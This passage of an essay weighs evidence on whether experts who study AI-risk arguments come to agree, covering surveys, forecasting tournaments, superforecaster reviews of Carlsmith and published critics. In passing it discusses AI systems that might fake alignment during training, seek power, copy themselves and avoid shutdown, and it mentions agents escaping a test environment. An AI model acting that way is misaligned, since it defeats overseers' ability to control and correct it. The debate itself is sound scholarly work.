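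Asking experts whether they know a term is probably not a fair test of whether they know the idea. Forty-three percent of the experts had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples, though many of them must do this in their jobs. Fifty-one percent agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

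Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 63 percent barely knew the term, at least 40 percent of the sample must have agreed without knowing the term well. At least 20 percent must have thought that researchers should be concerned and also that the risks are overstated. Those two views are consistent, so the 77 percent figure is a poor measure of how worried people are.

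Of the people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 29 percent thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. That is only about seven people, but such informed dissenters should be uncommon if premise 2 is true.

### A randomized reading test

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to find out whether arguments change minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an excerpt from Russell on why AI might not do what we want, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast *Situational Awareness*, and a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI. The WIRED article was the baseline because it didn't mention existential risk.

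Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, but very different texts had similar effects.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a study reliably detects a difference only if the average reader of one text is more concerned afterward than about 80 percent of the readers of another. The readings also took under five minutes. If people with a low opinion of the subject were more likely to quit, the remaining readers would have been easier to persuade than the full sample.

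Even so, the experiment doesn't fit well with the study's conclusion that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, giving people the arguments should have helped. Some participants' comments also suggest real disagreement. One objected to the argument's reasoning, rightly or wrongly, saying that the reading extended a trend on a graph and that doing the same for computer chips would eventually give you impossibly small transistors.

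### Conversations with 97 researchers

Vael Gates gave researchers more time to respond by interviewing 97 of them in February and March 2022. Gates chose nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences. In the interviews, Gates explained the main arguments in plain words, which avoids much of the problem with vocabulary.

Seventy-six percent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Gates says in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most interviewees hadn't thought much about the future more than 50 years ahead. So in 2022, most AI researchers probably hadn't engaged with the case for AI risk, whether or not they agreed with it. This may have changed quickly, since two-thirds of the experts in Field's later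 survey knew at least a little about the alignment problem.

Gates asked researchers about the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Some thought engineers would solve these problems in the normal course of building AI, or would catch them in testing. Others said that designers wouldn't give a machine an objective that caused such behavior, that people or other AI systems would supervise it, or that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned to be safe. Some pointed out that humans also have conflicting goals. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

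These objections are relevant, even though most of the people raising them had never studied the subject. They may still be wrong. Advocates would answer the point about testing, for example, by saying that a machine smarter than its testers could anticipate the tests. But the interviews show that a researcher who has never heard of alignment can still say which step of the argument she doubts.

Another 22 percent thought that AI with general, human-level abilities would never arrive, most often because they didn't see the progress so far leading to it. Researchers who accepted either of Gates's arguments usually expected such AI. Some researchers may therefore have changed their minds since 2022 because AI improved, without hearing a new argument.

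The interviews seem to have changed some people's minds. Of the 58 researchers whom Gates asked, 24 (41 percent) said they had changed their minds about something during the conversation. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes. If none of the other 39 changed their minds, the figure would be 25 percent. Five or six months later, 51 percent of those who replied reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent had done something new at work as a result.

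Gates's interviews provide better evidence of persuasion than the reading test, perhaps because an interviewer can answer each person's objections. But people who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs didn't necessarily become more worried. They may also have exaggerated the effect to please an interviewer they liked, and no comparison group talked to Gates about something else.

### Four explanations

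There are at least four possible reasons why researchers who know more about the arguments seem somewhat more worried.

Learning the arguments may persuade researchers to worry more, as premise 2 implies. Someone could test this by giving randomly chosen researchers a course on AI risk and asking for their estimates of the risk a year later. One comparison group would take a course on an unrelated subject. A second would take an equally well-taught course on the case against AI risk, because bad arguments can also be persuasive. If the courses for and against each moved people toward their own conclusions, the experiment would have measured the effect of the teaching more than the quality of the arguments.

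Worry may also lead people to read more. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents may have thought a lot about the subject because they were already concerned. Kestin and Soares's survey of a self-selected Harvard audience doesn't fit this pattern, since the well-read members arrived no more worried than the rest. The best way to find out whether the worry or the reading came first would be to survey machine learning PhD students when they start and every year afterward. If those who are worried at the start go on to read more, and those who read more don't then become more worried, the reading isn't causing their worry.

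The third possibility is that knowing the vocabulary is mostly a sign of belonging to the AI safety community, whose members learn both the terms and the opinions from their colleagues. This could explain much of Field's correlation but not the difference that Grace and colleagues found, because they didn't ask about terms. One test would be to recalculate the correlation without the safety researchers. Another would use "coherent extrapolated volition", a term in Field's survey for the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. This proposal gives no particular reason to think that AI is dangerous. If knowing the term predicts worry as well as knowing "instrumental convergence" does, community membership probably explains the correlation better than the arguments do.

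Finally, worried people may be more willing to answer surveys about AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He had clearly thought about the subject, so he would probably have counted as well-informed.

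AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that this kind of bias produced the survey's overall result. The invitation didn't mention risk, participants received $50, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part because of strong feelings about it.

But this reply doesn't explain the difference between 5 percent and 9 percent. People's opinions about AI risk can affect whether they respond only if they already have one, so any such bias would mainly affect the group who had thought a lot about it. Suppose 40 percent of all researchers in that group would give a figure of 9 percent or more. If 15 percent of the less worried ones respond and 22.5 percent of the more worried ones do, the two will be equally represented in the survey, and the median will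 be about 9 percent. A modest difference in willingness to respond could therefore create the whole gap. Researchers could check by phoning a random sample of people who didn't respond and asking them only how much they have thought about the subject and how likely they think extinction is.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Gates's interviews suggest that the arguments persuade some people, but the reading test found no clear effect, and the median estimate didn't rise as the case became better known. So greater worry among well-informed researchers is only weak evidence that the case is sound. Suppose this pattern has a 90 percent chance of appearing if the case is sound, and a 70 percent chance if it isn't, because worried people would still read more and answer more surveys. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, which would raise someone's belief in the case from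 10 percent to about 12.5 percent.

Premise 1 is easier to test than premise 2, because testing it doesn't require knowing why people hold their views. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymized data, so anyone can count how many of the researchers who gave extinction a chance of 1 percent or less had thought about the subject a lot. If most of them had, it would be hard to argue that they dissent because they haven't thought about it.

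## What happens when skeptics and advocates study each other's arguments

Surveys can't show whether the arguments for AI risk change minds. A more direct method is to bring together people who disagree, have them study each other's reasons, and see whose views change. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried this twice.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, explained them and argued with one another online.

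The organizers wanted honest estimates and serious attempts at persuasion, but they couldn't reward anyone for being right about 2100. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes the incentives they used in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They set money aside to reward accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For the distant questions, they asked participants for their own estimates, then rewarded them for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants could also earn bonuses for writing persuasive reasons.

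The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The organizers counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent.

The two groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The groups' dates for much more advanced AI were also fairly similar, at 2046 and 2060. But AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. Karger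 found that short-term forecasts hardly differed between the third of participants who worried most about AI and the third who worried least. This makes it hard to use early results to decide who is right about extinction. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found the two groups about equally accurate so far.

FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated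 how worried the other participants would be, as you would expect of people who mostly talk to others who share their worry.

### Had they absorbed the arguments?

Scott Alexander gave a different explanation on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to take them in.

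He relied heavily on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causes, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. But the man probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

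Other participants had similar complaints. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another kept wishing he could call people instead of writing comments. A participant who doubted existential risk altogether wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that it was tedious to keep rewording the same doubt to fit slightly different questions. He thought the tournament felt a bit like a push poll, a survey that tries to nudge people toward an opinion.

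Karger, who read many of the exchanges, told 80,000 Hours that some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." He also pointed out that you can always say people should have spent longer on a subject. About 51 percent of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the tournament can't show how much the full group would have changed its views. Karger suspects that those who left wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway.

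Alexander didn't think his objection explained everything. He called the result "a real, strong disagreement" and lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent. He said his strongest reason for not going lower was McCluskey's account, in which the superforecasters made arguments that Alexander had heard many times and thought were bad. The poor quality of those arguments is weak evidence, because McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

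### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

FRI designed its next project partly to test the objection that people hadn't engaged with the arguments. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people and had them work only on AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

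The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Organizers or other participants had noticed that these skeptics explained their forecasts well. One of the domain experts says in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that he had already published his reasons for expecting AI to automate jobs only gradually. He thinks getting most of the way to an outcome like full automation or extinction is much easier than getting all the way.

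The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely for people who could present the case for worry clearly.

Before the project started, FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the online forum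 when people became combative.

FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics had more to read, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
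| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell slightly, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the other side. Five raised their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, and four lowered theirs. None of them finished above 2 percent.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Little of this can be credited to the skeptics. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

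At the start, the concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the skeptics'. At the end, they were about 210 times as high.

### How well they understood each other

At the end of the project, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues then compared the arguments each group gave for its own position with those the other group gave for that position.

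The skeptics' own arguments fell into six themes. When the concerned group described the skeptics' case, they named four of them: extinction would need many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the case for worry is mostly theoretical, and people would probably be able to control dangerous AI. They mostly missed the other two, that we lack evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people and that 2100 is too soon.

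The skeptics did at least as well. They produced five of the concerned group's six themes, including instrumental convergence, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and the pressure on companies to be careless. They missed the theme that *avoiding* extinction would also need many things to go right, though FRI quotes only one concerned participant who raised it. One skeptic, whom the study calls Blake, wrote from the concerned group's perspective: "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument" for ignoring instrumental convergence.

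This is good evidence of understanding, but not the best possible. FRI's researchers judged the match themselves, knowing who had written what, and writing three short arguments is much easier than defending them for an hour. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. When asked a more general question, seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied.

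Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks to develop. An Advocate could reasonably believe this, as long as she holds believers to the same standard.

### What divided them

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

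The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent, so part of the disagreement was about how soon these outcomes might happen. Some of the skeptics objected to being thought unconcerned. One said a 1 percent risk was high, and another thought the same policies were needed whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

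The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The last disagreement explains only part of the gap between their forecasts. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity, which allows for billions of survivors, the medians were still 1 percent and 32 percent.

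Rosenberg and colleagues found different habits of thought behind these disagreements. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group was more likely to start from the history of other species, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents after arriving there. It was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction and wanted real examples.

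This difference can keep two people disagreeing however well they understand each other. Suppose they both start at 1 percent, read the same long argument, and find no mistake in it. One thinks she is nine times as likely to find no mistake in an argument like this when its conclusion is true as when it is false, so she moves to about 8 percent. The other thinks he is only 1.5 times as likely, because he has seen many clever arguments fail, so he moves to about 1.5 percent. To settle this, they would need to know how often multi-step arguments about new technologies have turned out to be right, which they can't learn by rereading this one. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a version of this question as open, asking whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

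The skeptics could at least say what evidence would change their views. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned group would become less worried if none did.

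Even so, FRI calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A skeptic might put the risk at 1 percent and give some event a 20 percent chance. If the event happens, she raises her estimate to about 3.4 percent, and if it doesn't, she lowers it to about 0.4 percent. FRI used an example like this to show roughly how informative a good crux was. Her estimate could more than triple and still be far below that of an advocate who puts the risk at 20 percent, which is why a useful question can have such a small effect on the gap.

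One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI thinks the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign that something surprising had come to light. This is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may be slow to respond to an argument that each member finds fairly good.

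Events may change people's minds more than arguments do. In its mid-2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The experts were guessing what they would believe in each case, but the fivefold difference is much larger than any shift that eight weeks of discussion produced in either group's median.

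### How much eleven people can show

A group of 11 is small, but it's large enough to rule out some versions of premise 2, the claim that experts who engage mostly come to agree. If studying the case properly persuaded half of all capable skeptics, there would be only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that all 11 would stay unpersuaded. If it persuaded one in five, there would be a 9 percent chance, so the study can't exclude that. (Both figures treat the 11 as independent, which they weren't quite, since they shared a forum.)

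The skeptics weren't typical. FRI picked people who still disagreed strongly with the case for AI risk after months in a tournament that discussed it, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. This is the reverse of the drop-out filter, and its effect was probably modest because the tournament persuaded so few people. An Advocate could also object that premise 2 is about experts and only two of the 11 skeptics were domain experts. That's fair, but then she can't count the agreement of well-read non-experts either.

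The concerned group had its own reasons not to change its views. Many worked on AI safety or came to the project through the funder's network, so becoming less worried might have meant losing a job or friends. They also spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics did, although they presumably knew the subject much better when they started.

Experts on other subjects are also slow to change sides when they work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed such projects, 13 projects in total. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. They could usually run an experiment together, which nobody can do with extinction. The stalemate over AI is therefore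 not very surprising, and it doesn't show that the arguments on either side are unusually bad.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report for his employer, Open Philanthropy, arguing that AI systems might seek power and permanently take it from humanity. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability below is conditional on the premises above it being true.

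| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It will be feasible to build the relevant kind of AI | 65% | 80% |
| There will be strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems will seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They will permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
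| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more convinced of the first half of Carlsmith's argument than he was. Their estimates for the first three premises multiply to a 42 percent chance that people will have the means and motive to build the AI he describes and that a safe version will be much harder to build than an unsafe one. His multiply to 21 percent. They were far less convinced of the second half. Assuming the first three premises hold, they gave the last three a combined chance of about 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent or so.

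These superforecasters mostly doubted that AI systems that went wrong would get far enough to take over. An advocate who set out to convince them that advanced AI was coming, or that it would be hard to control, would therefore be explaining the wrong things. Part of the gap isn't about forecasting, since whether permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out. But even if the superforecasters had agreed with him about that, multiplying their numbers would give only about a 0.5 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

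Multiplying all six of the superforecasters' numbers gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1 percent. The two can differ because the medians for each premise needn't multiply to the median for the whole argument. Some people also think splitting an argument into many steps makes it look less likely than it is, because readers forget to assume the earlier steps are true or are reluctant to give any step a very high number. Like FRI's skeptics, the superforecasters became more worried when they looked further ahead. They gave a 6 percent chance that AI as capable as people, if it arrives by 2070, gets out of control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200.

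These reviews avoid some of the drop-out filter, because a reviewer has a reason to keep reading after she rejects a premise, and they show where she disagrees. But the superforecasters first wrote their reviews alone, then discussed them as a team, and other superforecasters seem to have added forecasts later. Some of the final forecasts may therefore come from people who read the report less closely than the original reviewers did.

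Carlsmith read the reviews, and their written arguments didn't persuade him much. But he says he has become somewhat more skeptical of his own view because superforecasters generally give lower numbers than his "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". He reasons that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower numbers must make him less so. His view didn't change much, partly because he had already expected many thoughtful people to disagree with him.

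He also suggests that successful forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they weigh them. If so, an Advocate can't conclude that their forecasts are wrong just because their written reasons are unimpressive. But a Skeptic could trust those forecasts too much, since the forecasters earned their reputations on questions with much shorter time horizons.

### A single talk or a single paragraph

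People with less time or stronger sympathies can change their views much faster. At the Harvard event where Nate Soares presented the case that AI could cause human extinction, Kestin and Soares found that estimates of the risk rose by an average of 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the subject, 10 points among those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Estimates fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts.

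By the end of the event, the participants who had heard least beforehand tended to be the most worried, which hadn't been true when they arrived. This is roughly the opposite of what you would expect from premise 2, although the best-informed participants probably learned little that was new to them.

The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. Kestin and Soares interpret the general link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but hearing one side of a complicated dispute often makes it seem simpler, which could also raise confidence.

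The event wasn't entirely one-sided. Among other objections, Kestin asked whether AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier designs would have. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate such objections, but with so few experts, any difference in how they responded may be due to chance.

Soares, the president of MIRI, was also measuring the effect of his own talk right after giving it. Some attendees may have felt they ought to look persuaded, even in an anonymous poll, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Nobody polled them again a month later, and no comparable audience heard an equally practiced Skeptic.

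In AI Impacts' polls of the American public, a paragraph of objections seems to have undone the effect of a paragraph of argument. Of the people who saw counterarguments, 18 percent raised their estimates and more than half lowered them. Of those who didn't, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. However, the rounds differed in other ways, and the one with counterarguments had only 40 people. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might have reversed the result again. Field gave AI experts short readings without counterarguments, and these had no clear effect.

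Some of the changes in participants' estimates may have had little to do with reasoning. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points. The argument least effective at raising them told people that experts take extinction seriously and give it, for example, a 5 percent chance. A commenter suggested that many participants lowered their estimates toward the experts' number, since their average was already 24 percent. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then lowered his estimate from 26 percent to zero.

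The format in which people answer can matter more than what they have read. In AI Impacts' polls, people gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement of the tournament, FRI found that members of the public who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave answers about a million times lower than those who used percentages. An FRI employee said the size of the difference had surprised the team, though he expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less.

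### What it means when people do or don't come round

The skeptics in FRI's study and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report are counterexamples to premise 2. An Advocate who tells a reader that people who engage with the arguments tend to come to agree should mention them. She can still say that they are mistaken, but she can't explain their disagreement by saying they haven't read the arguments.

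The fact that FRI's 11 skeptics stayed unpersuaded is only weak evidence that the case for AI risk is wrong. Suppose people as settled in their views as these skeptics would stay unpersuaded 90 percent of the time if the case is sound and 97 percent of the time if it isn't. Even if all 11 count as independent, someone who gave the case a 10 percent chance of being sound should lower that only to about 5 percent. The 11 concerned participants also heard the best arguments from people who disagreed with them, and they remained much more worried than the skeptics. If they were as stubborn as the skeptics, this is about equally strong evidence in the other direction, so the two roughly cancel out.

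A newcomer's conviction after a talk is also weak evidence, because a speaker as good as Soares might have persuaded him with an unsound argument. Readers in AI Impacts' main poll found the dummy argument about music more compelling than most of the real ones. To find out whether his new belief depends on having heard only one side, he could read the superforecasters' public reviews of Carlsmith's report and see how convinced he still is.

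## Whether critics and advocates have in fact answered each other

Superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report because someone asked them to, but most of the argument about AI risk has no organizer and takes place in journals, essays, podcasts and blog comments. Advocates who say that critics haven't engaged are usually talking about this public record. It can show whether informed critics exist, which premises they reject, and whether anyone has answered them. But it can't be used to estimate how many dissenting experts have engaged, because most of them have never published on the subject.

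### Critics who reject a particular premise

Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, is as much an Insider as anyone. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed the holes she saw in an argument she had heard in many conversations. The argument depends on machines pursuing a goal by every available means, since only such machines have a reason to take control of everything. Grace pointed out that a machine can be good at achieving a goal without pursuing it that way. She imagined AI systems that make plans and forecasts to keep Walmart profitable but never try to manipulate everyone's brains, because nobody designed them to do so. Companies would have some reason to prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unexpected ways.

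Grace also doubted that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one thing out of a description of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could lead to a terrible future. Grace replied that a face without a nose looks very wrong too, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might.

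Alignment researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published a detailed response that autumn. Advocates usually answer the example of the faces by saying that an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest, and the image that scores highest on a face detector often doesn't look like a face. This is a good answer if future AI systems will search for the highest score in that way, which Grace disputes in her first objection.

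Grace wrote that she hadn't read much of the literature and that some of the gaps might already have been filled. An Outsider who admitted the same would probably be told to read the literature first.

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, he argues among other things that good ideas get harder to find as research goes on, and that the slowest step in a process limits the whole. Whether he is right depends partly on how much software improves each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that making the software twice as good also makes research twice as fast. If each doubling of total research improves the software by 1.25 doublings, each software doubling will take about 13 percent less time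 than the one before, and progress will accelerate. At 0.8 doublings, each will take about 19 percent longer, and progress will slow down. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who take the possibility of runaway acceleration seriously, tried to estimate this number from past progress.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the premise that people will be unable to make AI do what they intend. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), they argue that developers can inspect and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do to a child or an employee. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, answered that this may be true of systems like today's language models but not of the different kinds of AI he expects later.

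In 2024 Belrose and Pope criticized a more specific argument that Carlsmith had discussed. According to this argument, many different goals would give an AI a reason to behave well during training and wait for a chance to pursue them, while few goals are the ones its developers want, so training will probably produce an AI that only pretends to share the developers' goals. Belrose and Pope replied that the same kind of counting would prove that AI systems can't learn anything. There are far more ways to fit a set of examples and get new cases wrong than to fit them and get new cases right, yet trained systems usually get new cases right. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this style of argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance.

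Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that one should count the programs a network could be running and give simpler programs more weight. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks learn, and Hubinger thinks it still gives reason to worry about pretenders. The two sides now disagree about which way of counting matches real training, which is a much narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone, and one that experiments can help answer.

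Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute several premises. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, first published in April 2025, they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without any technical breakthrough. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, held three public debates with them. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* then argued against six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment. The project's members also thanked Narayanan and Kapoor for their effort to engage.

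Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, complain that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another. Unlike most people who complain about misunderstanding, they also warn some of their own supporters that anyone who had moved toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood it.

### Dismissals that miss the argument

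Advocates still have plenty to complain about in how critics treat their arguments. The psychologist Steven Pinker has dismissed AI risk since the 2010s. Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* accuses him of attacking straw men and of quoting at least two scholars completely out of context in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, which he declined, but he published an open letter with four arguments. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But instrumental convergence, which Bostrom described in 2012, doesn't require such a desire.

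Another of Pinker's arguments does address a premise. He says that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that AI models that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest, and cites a finding that one general factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in their benchmark scores. He also mentions a 2017 parody that used Pinker's reasoning to conclude that machines can never be bigger than people, since size has several dimensions too. Alexander lists doubts about further progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, all of which later models proved wrong. In his letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated language models. Alexander admits that he hadn't proposed the debate to seek truth.

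Other critics reject AI risk because of how language models work. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "just a word guessing program", and collects similar lines from left-wing magazines. But you can't infer what a program can achieve from a description of what it calculates. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every human player even though it only calculates moves.

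Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, so he doesn't underestimate the technology. In the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk asks him about an incident in which AI agents escaped a controlled test environment and went online to look for answers. Kaplan calls extinction "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction and is about as worrying as an alien landing. But an idea's origin in science fiction isn't evidence that it is false, and doesn't explain why Bostrom's argument fails, if it does. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible it sounds. That may be so, but a technology that could help make vaccines could also get out of control.

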